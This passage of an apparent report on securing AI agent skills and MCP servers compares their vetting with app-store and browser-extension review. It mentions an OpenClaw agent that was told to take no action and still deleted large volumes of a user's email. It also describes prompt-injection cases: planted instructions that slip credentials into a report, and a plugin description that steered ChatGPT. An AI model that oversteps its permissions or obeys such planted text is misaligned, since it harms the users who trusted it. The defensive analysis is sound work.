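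Today's skills have nothing this strong. The optional tool list in Anthropic's skill format doesn't restrict what a skill can do, and support for it may vary between agents. Pandey and colleagues contrast this with browser extensions and skills for Amazon's Alexa, where the software enforced permissions and developers asked for more than they needed. Agent skill authors have little reason to list anything. If hosts began enforcing manifests, authors would probably ask for too much, and somebody would still have to judge whether each request was reasonable.

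*SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that combines a manifest with runtime enforcement. A baseline policy sets the default permissions for each session, the manifest declares what the skill may require, and a session record holds the rules currently in force. Each rule has a priority, which the host uses to resolve conflicts between rules.

Limits are harder to enforce on skills written in prose than on programs. The host can detect that the agent is trying to open a calendar, but it can't easily tell which of several loaded skills prompted the attempt. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, explains that a prose skill effectively runs inside the model's context, where the boundaries are permeable. Limiting the whole session is therefore easier than limiting one skill within it.

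A fixed list also can't adjust to the user's current task. A backup skill may need every document one day and a single folder the next. *SkillScope* (2026) proposes allowing an action only if the current task both permits and requires it. This is a better test in principle, but software has to work out what the task requires, and it will sometimes get that wrong.

OWASP also warns that a skill moved to another host may lose its restrictions without anyone noticing, because the new host doesn't recognise the manifest fields that set them.

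### Signatures and skill cards

A digital signature lets people check who released a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software uses a secret key to compute the signature from the files, and anyone with the matching public certificate can verify it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers the whole folder, including scripts and reference files, so strict verification fails if somebody alters a script or adds a file. By contrast, OWASP's sample code for checking signatures reads only one file, so it wouldn't detect a change to a script stored beside it.

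NVIDIA acknowledges that signing "does not prove a skill is safe." An attacker can put a valid signature on a password stealer. Signatures also would not have helped much in the main ClawHavoc campaign, because the malware was outside the skill folders.

Signatures make impersonation harder. Somebody who copies an NVIDIA skill to another directory and adds malware can't produce a valid NVIDIA signature without the company's key. If the publisher is unknown, though, the signature only shows that the same key signed two releases, and a banned publisher can make a new key. This is why OWASP also wants platforms to verify publishers' identities.

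A skill card is a short document that describes what people are accepting. In *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust*, NVIDIA asks for the skill's purpose, its owner, the credentials it needs, its output, and its known risks. The risks should be described specifically. "The skill uses APIs" is too vague, so the card should state what data goes to which service and what must never leave the machine. A reviewer should be able to understand the card without opening the source code.

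The author writes the card, so a dishonest author can write a reassuring one, but a specific false statement is useful evidence. If the author states on the card that only software package names leave the machine, and a sandbox run shows the skill uploading a password file, the platform can remove the skill without arguing about what the author intended.

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* arranges these steps in a sequence. NVIDIA scans the skill, checks whether its catalogue already has a similar one, and has agents attempt a set of tasks with and without it, because a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse. The skill's author then completes the card, and signing comes last so that the signature covers the version people reviewed. Each step leaves a record that somebody else can check. But NVIDIA designed the pipeline for skills released under its own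 name, so it shows more about how to divide the work than about how to get strangers to cooperate.

### Containment instead of vetting

Some people would put most of the effort into containment. A wrong verdict matters less if the extension can't reach anything valuable, and a sandbox works the same way against new attacks as against known ones. In the earlier formula, c_i + p_i × H, vetting lowers the probability of harm, p_i, while containment lowers its size, H.

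Take the earlier example of a skill with 1,000 installers, where one skill in 300 is malicious and a malicious one costs each installer $1,500. Suppose a sandbox cuts that loss to $150 for a weather skill, which needs only one website, but to $1,200 for an email skill, which needs the inbox. These are the expected losses, leaving out the cost of the check and the sandbox:

| | No check | A check that catches half |
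|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Weather skill in a sandbox | $500 | $250 |
| Email skill in a sandbox | $4,000 | $2,000 |

For the weather skill, the sandbox alone works better than the check alone, and adding the check to the sandbox saves only another $250. For the email skill, the check is the better value. The numbers are invented, but containment should generally work best when an extension needs little access to do its job.

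Containment can vary with trust, and Jiang and colleagues propose four levels. At the first, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can also read the instructions. At the third, it can act on them with the user's approval or in a sandbox, and at the fourth, it can act alone within set limits. An unknown skill starts at the first level and needs evidence of its origin to move up, and a single violation should send it back down. The host must control these moves, since otherwise a skill's author could write a description that persuades the agent to promote it. Even at the second level, an agent that has read an instruction may follow it unless the host blocks its tools.

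OWASP notes that most OpenClaw users never set up their sandbox, and it recommends isolating skills by default and requiring users to opt out explicitly. Sandboxing is a good example of a job that a host maker can do once for millions of users, most of whom won't do it themselves.

Containment can be much stricter when the task is narrow. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes a payroll agent that the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salary or bank details. Protected hardware does the sensitive calculations and blocks anything outside the limits. According to the company, a hijacked agent would have no sensitive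 data to leak.

### An email skill

Email is much harder to contain. A skill that sorts an inbox and answers routine messages has to read and send mail, and an attacker needs the same two abilities to steal invoices or password-reset messages. The host could restrict the skill to the mail provider's servers, but the skill could still send stolen mail through those servers as an ordinary message.

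Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that a sandbox can't prevent harmful actions within the access it permits. They list four requirements for a secure agent. Its actions must come from the user's instructions, private data must go only where it is allowed to, hostile text must not distort the agent's judgement, and each extension must do only what it declares. None of the 11 defence systems they compared fully met all four. The general-purpose defences mostly assume that extensions are honest, while those for OpenClaw restrict extensions without guaranteeing that they behave as declared. The comparison is based on the systems' designs, so it doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed.

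A stricter rule could allow mail only to approved addresses, which would stop even a cleverly written skill from sending anything to an attacker's address. But the assistant also couldn't answer a new customer until somebody approved the address. The rule wouldn't prevent every leak either. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, a planted instruction adds credentials to a report that the user wanted to send to a teammate. They also point out that somebody has to write such rules for each tool, which becomes impractical with many third-party skills.

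Alternatively, the skill could write drafts and leave the user to press send. This removes the attacker's easiest way to get data out, but it adds another approval for every message, and people who get fifty drafts a day will probably stop reading them closely.

Only the user or employer can limit how much mail the skill can read. A shop could set up a separate mailbox for customer enquiries and keep its bank statements and password resets elsewhere. A malicious skill could still steal the enquiries, but it couldn't read the bank statements or password resets.

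Limits on access also help when nobody is malicious. OWASP describes how Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta AI, asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, but it deleted large volumes of email before anyone stopped it. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything. IMDA likewise prefers controls that block a tool over prompts that ask the agent not to use it.

Containment has reduced the harm the email skill could do, but the shop still has to trust it with customers' messages and should find out who wrote it.

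### How existing frameworks assign duties

OWASP lists separate duties for publishers, platform operators and users. Publishers should sign their skills, request as few permissions as possible, document what the skills do, fix vulnerabilities and disclose what data they collect. Platform operators should scan every skill, verify publishers, warn users about risky permissions, remove malicious skills quickly and accept reports. Users should install only from trusted publishers, understand the permissions they grant, review their installed skills from time to time, report problems and keep their software up to date.

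OWASP gives no separate list for the makers of agent hosts or models. It recommends enforcing permissions while skills run and isolating skills by default, but it presents these as general measures and assigns them to no one. Both are mostly jobs for the host's maker. This is a serious gap, because users can't usefully review permissions that the host doesn't enforce.

Under IMDA's guidance, the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. Its leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections, and staff complete their training and report problems. IMDA advises organisations to set out the obligations of outside suppliers in contracts, including those of companies that host MCP servers, and to ask suppliers for logs and narrowly limited access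 keys. If a supplier can't provide these, the organisation should look for an alternative or give the agent less access. For MCP servers, IMDA also recommends keeping an approved list and running any code in a sandbox.

This advice suits a bank better than a student, because somebody who installs a free skill from an author known only by a username has no contract to negotiate and no security team. They can still give the agent less access, which is probably the most useful part of the advice for them.

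Cloud computing companies have divided security duties with their customers for years under a "shared responsibility model". The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. Customers look after their data, their accounts and their settings. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, while the provider of a managed database handles those updates itself. By analogy, the developer of an MCP server that runs on the developer's own machines should take on more responsibility for security than the author of a skill folder, because the user can inspect and confine the folder.

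The cloud analogy is imperfect because an agent user may depend on a skill author, a directory, a host maker and a model developer who have no agreement with one another. A cloud customer usually has a contract with an identifiable provider, and even so, customers have often exposed private files by choosing the wrong settings.

### The MCP Registry

The main objection to dividing the work is that each party can leave the vetting to someone else. IMDA itself warns that involving several actors can diffuse accountability. The official MCP Registry, a central catalogue of MCP servers, shows how this can happen even when everyone is open about what they leave to others.

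The Model Context Protocol project (2025) introduced its registry as a starting point where developers publish information about their own servers. Other marketplaces and companies' private directories would then adapt that information for their users. The project's registry checks that publishers control the GitHub account or web domain they publish under, but its maintainers rely on "the broader ecosystem" to scan the code.

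In their moderation policy, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol project advise people to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers merely for having security vulnerabilities. For closer checks, they largely rely on the package registries the code comes from, such as npm, PyPI and Docker, or on other directories that reuse the listings, such as GitHub's.

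Each of these decisions is defensible. The registry is a community project with few moderators, and it would be odd for it to repeat npm's work. But npm has no human review before publication either, and nothing in the policy indicates that npm has agreed to look for hidden instructions in a tool's description. If a server runs on its developer's machine, there may be no package to scan. A host that takes its list directly from the registry also skips the directories that were supposed to check servers afterwards. A server can therefore reach users without anyone having examined it, even though everyone involved has done what they agreed to do.

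Removal has a similar weakness. When the maintainers take down a server, they mark it as deleted, but its description normally stays available through the registry's interface. Directories that copied the listing may remove it, but the policy doesn't require them to.

Skill directories also fail to warn each other about malicious skills. OWASP cites Snyk's finding that the same attackers published malicious skills on both ClawHub and skills.sh, which didn't share scan results. One directory could have deleted a skill while the other continued to offer it.

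### Naming who does what

Defenders of divided duties can reply that the registry's policy is too vague about who does the rest. If scanning is left to "the broader ecosystem" rather than a named company, there is nobody to complain to when a scan is late. On this view, every duty should have one owner, and the next party should refuse to continue until it has evidence that the owner did the job.

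The developer of an MCP server could supply a signed list of the server's tools and the data they need. A named directory could scan each version and publish the result. The host would then refuse to connect to any server without a current scan result, and the user would choose which accounts the server could access. If the directory failed to scan a server, the connection would fail and somebody would notice. In the registry today, users can't tell a server with a missing scan from one with a clean scan.

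IMDA recommends a similar default for agents' actions. The system should deny an action if the people who approve it are unreachable, or if it is a new kind of action that no policy covers. IMDA also describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC divides duties for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the AI team builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The case study doesn't measure whether this division prevents mistakes, but assigning duties this way means there is someone to ask when one happens.

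When the work of vetting is divided, someone must also be responsible for passing warnings on to the agent. Two scanners had flagged the ClawHub skill called "update", but nobody had made sure their warnings reached the agent.

PwC can assign these jobs because it employs the people who do them. Nobody has that authority over an open ecosystem, but extensions have to go through a host to work, and the host's maker can set conditions for its own product. The host maker could refuse unsigned extensions, look up scan results and turn on the sandbox without waiting for the other parties to agree. This would make some harmless extensions harder to use, and a competing host could attract users by skipping the checks. Host makers may therefore need pressure from large customers or the law to take on the job.

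## What app-store review has caught and missed

Host makers who set conditions for extensions would be following the example of Apple and Google. Apple has decided what may run on iPhones since it opened the App Store in 2008, and Google does much the same for Android phones through Google Play. Each company controls an operating system, the main store for it and the rules developers must accept. No agent directory has that much power or that long a record, so app stores are good evidence of what a well-funded platform can catch.

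### How Apple and Google check an app

An iPhone developer first enrols with Apple, normally for $99 a year, and receives a certificate for signing apps. The certificate lets Apple trace a bad app to an account. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected more than 138,000 fraudulent enrolments in 2025.

When a developer submits an app, software checks it for malware and rule violations. According to Apple (2022), a person then reviews every app and every update. The reviewer checks that the app matches the description on its page and has a good reason for the access it requests, so Apple may refuse a tic-tac-toe game that requests access to the camera. Apple now also uses AI to compare apps and to flag suspicious changes in updates for reviewers. If an approved app turns out to be harmful, Apple can remove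 it and close the developer's account.

The process Google describes relies more on software. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app, repeats checks after publication, and uses generative AI to help human reviewers find malicious patterns. Its phone scanner, Play Protect, also examines apps from any source. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

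Apple's human reviewers have little time for each app. In 2009, 40 reviewers handled 8,500 apps and updates a week, and Fortune (2009) repeated an estimate that each reviewer had about six minutes per app. By the time of a 2021 trial, Apple had 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week. Submissions have since risen to about 175,000 a week, which would leave seven minutes each if Apple still had 500 reviewers.

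In seven or even 12 minutes, a reviewer can notice that a calculator app requests access to the user's contacts, but can't analyze the program thoroughly. Researchers needed longer than that to read a single agent skill, and most skills are much smaller than an app.

### What two million rejections measure

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions reviewed, 2,093,244 rejected and 193,035 developer accounts terminated. Google reports that it kept more than 1.75 million apps off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts that year.

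Most of Apple's rejections have little to do with security. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in 1,354,418 rejections, and its safety rules in 151,159. The safety rules also cover offensive content, and privacy violations come under another heading, so the safety figure isn't a count of malware. Apple can also reject the same app several times before accepting it, and it approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

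A bigger problem is that we can't calculate sensitivity, the share of bad apps a store catches, without knowing how many it misses. Google's published figure of 1.75 million blocked apps would be the same whether it missed 10,000 bad apps, which would make its review excellent, or a million, which would make it poor.

The trend doesn't show whether review is getting better either. heise online's *Google*, a German news report, says that Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024, so the number fell by about a quarter in a year. Google credits its preventive measures, which may well have deterred some attackers, but the number would also fall if its checks got worse. Apple's rejections rose from more than 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions in 2024, according to Apple (2025), to nearly 2.1 million of 9.1 million, and Apple presents that rise as a success too. As a share of submissions, its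 rejections fell slightly, and they are well below the 36% for 2019 that 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts* took from trial documents.

Removals are better evidence of misses, since Apple can only remove an app that is already in the store. In 2025 Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud, equal to about 4% of the 2.17 million apps in the store. It also reports removing nearly 59,000 apps that changed after review to commit financial fraud, and the two figures probably overlap. Both figures include only the misses Apple later found, and they don't show how many people had installed the apps by then.

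### Unwanted apps on 12 million Android phones

Independent researchers have come closer to measuring what gets through review. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from 12 million Android devices whose owners ran a security company's software between June and September 2019. The records covered 7.9 million apps and often showed which program had installed them. The study counted an app as unwanted if at least four of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, which includes outright malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising software.

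| Where the app came from | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of apps from that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and copies of old phones | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Unexplained installers from phone makers and networks | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

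An app from the web was about six times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. These rates are a poor measure of what Google's review catches, because the people who publish on the open web aren't the same people who submit to Google. Some attackers never try Google Play because they expect to fail, which is a benefit of review but doesn't involve catching a bad app.

Google Play was nevertheless the source of two-thirds of unwanted installs, because most people get their apps there. Over four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, which Kotzias and colleagues consider no better than the record of Windows computers in companies. They had antivirus results for only 13% of the app files and counted the rest as harmless, so the true figure is probably higher. The most widespread malware family, Necro, reached 680,000 devices. It had got into popular Google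 Play apps, including the document scanner CamScanner, whose developers blamed an advertising component from another company. A reviewer who approved CamScanner because they trusted its developers would have missed the malware.

Rates at the other stores varied widely. Amazon's store had 0.7% and the Chinese phone maker Vivo's had 0.9%, while Huawei's had 11.7% and the Iranian store Bazaar had 10.5%. Some of this variation reflects the countries the stores serve and the apps people want there. But a phone can evidently have more than one store with a low rate, which is encouraging for agents, since nobody expects them all to use a single directory.

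### How much of the security comes from review

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020, partly because iPhone users could install apps only from the App Store. Apple defended the restriction on security grounds, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to work out how much of an iPhone's protection came from app review and how much from the phone itself.

She identified four protections against malware. Apple scans for known malware, requires developers to sign their code, confines each app to a sandbox, and reviews apps before they enter the store. Only the last depends on having a store. Epic's security expert, James Mickens, argued that the operating system provided all the important protection and that review was a secondary check.

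The judge agreed with much of this but found a gap in it. When an app requests access to something sensitive, the operating system asks the user, and users often approve by mistake, as the studies of Android permissions suggest. A fake dating app can request access to photos, as real dating apps do, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The sandbox doesn't prevent this even when it works as designed, because the user granted the access. A human reviewer might notice that the app is fake.

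The judge concluded that review adds security mainly by stopping apps that trick people. She also accepted that it was imperfect. Apple had limited ability to stop apps that changed their behaviour after review, and its former head of app review had put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which she considered relatively small. That rate doesn't separate harmful apps that Apple approved from good ones it refused, so it can't be used to calculate the share of harmful apps that review caught.

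The fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc were this kind of trick. An iPhone would have blocked the usual form of that attack without any review, because an app can't simply have the user install another program from a website. Most agents run on computers, where users can install programs that way, so agent directories need to catch tricks that Apple's reviewers can largely rely on the iPhone to block.

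The judge found in 2021 that only people could check whether an app matched its description. Language models now check this for skills, though they make many mistakes.

### Notarisation, verified developers and a code of practice

Epic also argued that Apple could review apps without being their only distributor. Apple already did something similar on the Mac through notarisation. A developer sends Apple the program, Apple scans it automatically, and the developer can then distribute it anywhere without the Mac showing a warning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in its brief supporting Epic's appeal that this model offered comparable security. EFF (2022) also objected that Apple applied its existing rules opaquely and inconsistently.

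Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that 110 instances of malware had got past notarisation on the Mac in 2020. But Apple had no equivalent count for the iPhone, and the judge gave his comparison of the two platforms little weight. She found that Apple could add human review to notarisation and then hand the app back to the developer to distribute elsewhere.

Epic still lost on this point. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for competition enforcement, explains that the appeal court required an alternative to be "virtually as effective" as Apple's restriction. Failing such a demanding legal test doesn't show that notarisation is much less safe.

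European law then forced Apple to try the idea. Since March 2024, iPhone users in the EU have been able to install apps from other stores, but Apple must first notarise each app. The Mac's scan is automatic, but for these apps a person also checks that the app works as described and doesn't endanger the user. Apple doesn't apply all the App Store's rules on content and business. Apple announced further changes for apps in the EU in August 2026, so the terms are still changing. A notarised agent extension could similarly come from any directory, as long as the host only loaded extensions with a valid signature from whoever had checked them.

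Google has chosen a lighter requirement, called developer verification, for Android apps from outside its store. Developers must prove who they are and register their apps, but Google doesn't have to approve what the apps do. Google opened verification to all developers in 2026. The timetable it announced in 2025 made verification compulsory from September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and from 2027 in other countries. Students and hobbyists can get an account exempt from the full requirements, but only a limited number of devices can install their apps.

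Verifying developers' identities makes it harder for a banned developer to come back under a new name. This would matter a great deal for agent skills, since a few accounts have published most of the known malicious ones. Verification doesn't prevent a first offence, and attackers can buy or steal identities. It also ends anonymity for developers with good reasons to want it, such as those who write tools for protesters.

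Under the UK government's voluntary code of practice for app store operators and developers, published in December 2022, operators should check apps against basic security and privacy requirements before listing them, give people a way to report vulnerabilities, and explain any refusal clearly to the developer. They should remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious, and look at the developer's other apps. An agent directory could adopt nearly all of this without owning an operating system. The 48-hour limit would be especially useful, because outsiders can check whether a platform met it.

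### Alexa skills and ChatGPT plugins

Voice assistants had extension stores before today's agents did. An Alexa skill adds a voice service to Amazon's speakers, and its code usually runs on a server that the developer controls. Amazon tested a skill before listing it but couldn't stop the developer from changing that code afterward, a problem that phone app reviewers mostly avoid.

Lentzsch and colleagues (2021) collected 90,194 distinct skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. They also tested the review process and found that they could publish a skill under an arbitrary company's name and change its server code after approval so that it asked users for information Amazon hadn't agreed to. About 23.3% of the skills with permission to use sensitive data didn't fully disclose the relevant types of data in their privacy policies.

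The researchers also looked for "skill squatting", which means giving a skill a name that sounds like a popular skill's so that Alexa opens it by mistake. The technique worked, but they found no substantial abuse of it. An Alexa skill could ask for a password, but it couldn't search the owner's computer for one, so attackers had less to gain than they do from an agent skill.

ChatGPT's first plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and withdrew the following year, were closer to today's extensions. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) worked out how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then searched OpenAI's store for plugins with the features those attacks would need. Some plugins asked users for login details to their own servers. Another's description included an instruction to answer in English, which ChatGPT followed even in parts of the conversation unrelated to the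 plugin. The researchers didn't accuse these developers of malice, but their examples show that OpenAI's review let through powerful plugins and that one plugin's text could affect the rest of the session. Phone makers solved the equivalent problem years ago by isolating apps from one another.

### Delay, refusals and self-interest

Delay was a smaller problem than one might expect. Apple said at the trial that it completed 96% of reviews within 24 hours, although one developer who testified thought the statistics were skewed. A day's wait is tolerable for most apps but less so for an urgent security fix, and it would be maddening for someone who improves a skill ten times in an afternoon.

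Arbitrary refusals are harder to measure. Developers complained in the Epic case that Apple's guidelines were unclear and that reviewers applied them inconsistently. Fewer than 1% of rejected developers appealed, according to 9to5Mac, but the others may have either accepted the decision or seen no point in arguing. In 2025, developers appealed against 26,305 removals and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because it had removed most of these apps for fraud or illegality. That is plausible, but Apple is judging its own decisions, and the rate would also be low if Apple were unwilling to reverse wrong ones.

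Game streaming is the clearest example of a commercial conflict of interest in app review. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google each tried to offer iPhone users a service that runs games on distant servers, and Apple rejected all three. In September 2020 Apple allowed such services on condition that every game went through the store as a separate app, and none of the three accepted. Apple did not require this of film or music services. It had an argument about ratings and parental controls, but it also earned most of its App Store revenue from games, and streaming threatened that revenue. Apple relaxed the rule in 2024.

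Apple's former head of app review testified that the company used review as a weapon against competitors, but the judge found little objective evidence for this beyond that testimony. So the record gives more reason to suspect particular rules than to think safety was a pretext all along.

The judge found that people download iPhone apps freely because they trust the store, which helps little-known developers. In an unvetted directory, a careful user should prefer well-known names, so the author of a good but obscure skill loses out.

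App review on phones seems to do more good than harm. Google Play does better than the open web in the Android figures, despite their problems, and the drawbacks of review seem modest when most decisions take a day. The worst abuses also happen because a store is the only one available, not because it checks apps. But the benefits depend on many supporting systems that agent directories don't have.

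### What agent directories lack

The most important protection that agent extensions lack is an operating system that confines each one. An iPhone app has its own storage, can't read another app's files, and has to ask before using the camera or contacts. These restrictions limit the damage when Apple misses a bad app. A skill usually gets access to whatever the agent can reach, so an attacker may get every password on the machine if ClawHub misses a bad one. Even if a skill directory caught the same share of bad submissions as Apple, its users would still be much worse off than iPhone users.

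Confinement also makes review easier. An app has to request access through permissions that the system enforces, so a reviewer with a few minutes can ask why a torch app needs the microphone. Skill authors rarely declare what access their skills need, so a reviewer has to infer it from the written instructions.

Phone users also have few places to get apps. In most countries, iPhone users can install apps from only one store, so an app it refuses stays off nearly every iPhone. Android permits other sources, but Google Play accounted for 87% of installs in Kotzias and colleagues' data. By contrast, if ClawHub refuses a skill, its developer can post it on GitHub or in another directory the same day, and an agent may find it there without the user's help.

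Updates are also easier to control on phones. Apple reviews each new version, and Android accepts an update only if the developer signs it with the same key as before. But removing an app from a store does not always keep it off phones, since backups and copies of old phones accounted for 4.8% of unwanted installs on Android. People can likewise copy a bad skill to a new laptop after a directory has deleted it.

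Apple takes up to 30% of digital sales, and Epic's accounting expert estimated the App Store's operating margin at over 75%, a figure the judge found reasonable. Apple could easily afford many more than 500 reviewers. ClawHub gives skills away and earns nothing comparable from installs.

Agent hosts can get some of these benefits without a single store. Play Protect is probably the best model for them, because it runs on the device and checks apps from any source. A host could likewise scan each extension before loading it, including those copied from a friend. Google can make such checks the default on billions of phones because it controls the software that installs apps. Makers of agent hosts have similar control over the software that loads extensions.

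## What browser extension stores changed, and why

Browser makers also control the software that loads extensions, and they have spent more than a decade changing what it accepts. A browser extension is a small program, often written by a stranger, that adds a feature such as ad blocking or grammar checking to Chrome, Firefox or Edge. It is a closer precedent for agent extensions than a phone app because it works inside the user's logged-in sessions. If a user is logged in to their bank and email, an extension with permission to read every website can see both without knowing either password. Extensions also update themselves silently, so the code running today may not be the code the user chose or a reviewer read.

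Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that browser extensions, unlike skills, run in a sandbox, declare their permissions and are signed. Browser extension stores still had plenty of trouble, so skill directories will probably have more.

### Ways around the store

In the early 2010s, many Chrome users on Windows complained about extensions they had never chosen. Other programs on the computer could add extensions to Chrome, but Chrome was supposed to ask the user first. Google's *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (2013) explains that attackers bypassed this prompt. From 27 May 2014, Chrome on Windows accepted only extensions hosted in Google's Chrome Web Store, a change announced in Kay's *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* (2014). Developers could still load extensions they were working on, and companies could install extensions on employees' machines.

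A year later, Leichtling (2015) reported in *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* that requests for help with removing unwanted extensions had fallen by 75%. But Google had exempted the developer version of Chrome from the rule, and malware had begun forcing users onto that version. Google ended the exemption in May 2015 and extended the rule to Macs in July.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a similar problem. It let developers distribute extensions from their own websites and disabled bad ones remotely. By February 2015, nearly all the extensions that broke its rules came from outside its directory, and tracking them down had become impractical, according to Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015). Mozilla didn't want to force developers to use its directory, as Google had, so it decided that Firefox would require a Mozilla signature on every extension.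 Developers would upload an extension and, if it passed an automated check, get back a signed copy to distribute anywhere. If it failed, they could ask for a person to review it. Apple's notarisation works in much the same way.

Ordinary versions of Firefox would have no setting to turn off the signing requirement, because a malicious installer could have changed it. This annoyed people who had written extensions only for themselves and didn't see why they needed Mozilla's approval. Mozilla told them to get a signature without a public listing or use a special version of Firefox. In April, Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) acknowledged that most of the developers who responded worried about the extra burden and putting one organisation in charge.

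Chrome's rule still allowed inline installation, a feature introduced in 2011 that let developers put a button on their own websites to install an extension without the user visiting its store page. Google's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation* (2015) describes an ad that looked like a software update but led to an extension. Google disabled the button for extensions linked to deceptive sites and ads, and *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018) reports that complaints then fell by 65%. Fewer than 3% of extensions still used deceptive methods, but these drew 90% more complaints on average than the others.

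Google (2018) then ended inline installation for everyone, starting on 12 June for new extensions and 12 September for existing ones. A year later, Google said the change had reduced complaints about unwanted extensions by 18%. The targeted measure therefore seems to have achieved more than the general ban, though it had already dealt with many of the worst cases.

### Making review faster and code easier to read

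Once extensions had to go through Google or Mozilla, each company had to review them quickly enough for developers to accept the wait. Mozilla's reviewers handled 2,490 submissions in about a month in 2017. They finished 83% within five days, but 13% took more than ten days, according to Mozilla's *Add-ons Update* (2017).

On 21 September 2017, Mozilla stopped making most developers wait for human review before their extensions were published. Mozilla's *Extension review wait times are about to get much shorter* (2017) explains that extensions built on a newer, more limited programming interface would go through automatic checks and be published shortly after upload. People would review them later, starting with those that software rated riskiest. Mozilla reasoned that the new interface made extensions less likely to cause security problems, so limiting what extensions could do would partly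 replace reviewing them.

Soon afterwards, a commenter on the announcement reported that automatically approved extensions were mining cryptocurrency on users' computers. Mozilla replied that it had no clear policy on mining yet and had disabled the affected extensions. It later restored some human review before publication. *AMO review changes to high impact extensions*, a developer's post on Mozilla's support forum, quotes a notice that extensions with very large numbers of users now need a person's approval first.

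Google banned obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read, because it made extensions hard to review. The ban, announced in *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018), applied to new extensions from 1 October and gave existing ones until early January to comply. More than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked at the time contained obfuscated code. Developers could still remove spaces and shorten names, which makes programs load faster. Mozilla permits this too, but its *Add-on Policies* require developers to supply a readable original.

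In the same announcement, Google promised extra review for extensions that request powerful permissions. It also required two-step verification for developer accounts from 2019, because attackers might hijack the account behind a popular extension.

Even with unreadable code banned, an extension could download a script from its developer's server whenever it ran, so the developer could change what it did without submitting anything for review. Manifest V3, the third version of Google's rules for what extensions can do, forbids this. The rules are named after the manifest, the file in which an extension lists its parts and permissions. According to Google's *Manifest V3*, an extension may run only the JavaScript in its own package, where reviewers can inspect it.

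Google first described Manifest V3 in the 2018 announcement but phased out Manifest V2 slowly. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022, Chrome had disabled V2 extensions for all ordinary users by July 2025, and Google set 31 August 2026 for removing the last of them from the store. Microsoft (2026) announced the next phase of Edge's move to V3 on 7 August, when 95% of the top V2 extensions had already switched.

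These changes moved work between the parties:

| Change | More work for | Less work for |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome accepts only store extensions (2014) | Google, and developers who had used their own sites | Users who had to remove unwanted extensions |
| Firefox requires signatures (2015) | Developers outside Mozilla's directory, and Mozilla's reviewers when software rejected a file | Mozilla staff who hunted for bad extensions |
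| Firefox publishes before human review (2017) | Users who want to avoid unreviewed versions | Developers waiting for approval |
| Chrome ends inline installation (2018) | Developers, and users who must visit the store page | Google staff who policed deceptive buttons |
| Chrome bans obfuscated code (2018) | Developers who had hidden their code | Google's reviewers |
| Manifest V3 bans remote code (2018 to 2026) | Developers who had to rewrite extensions | Google's reviewers, who can see all the code in one place |

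Every change made more work for developers except Mozilla's in 2017, which saved them time but left users more exposed. In 2018, Google also started giving users more control over which sites an extension could read. But neither company relied mainly on users to check extensions. By then, both had plenty of evidence that users ended up with software they didn't want.

### What got through anyway

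Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used a daily archive of extensions listed in the store between July 2020 and May 2023 to study what they call security-noteworthy extensions. Google had removed some of these for containing malware and others for breaking store policies. The rest, taken from an earlier study, had a known security flaw that a website could exploit.

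| Group | Extensions | Users | Average users per extension | Share with no rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10,426 | 280 million | 27,000 | 52% |
| Policy violation | 15,404 | 63.3 million | 4,000 | 59% |
| Security flaw | 184 | 2.9 million | 16,000 | 47% |
| No known problem | 226,762 | Not reported | 11,000 | 32% |

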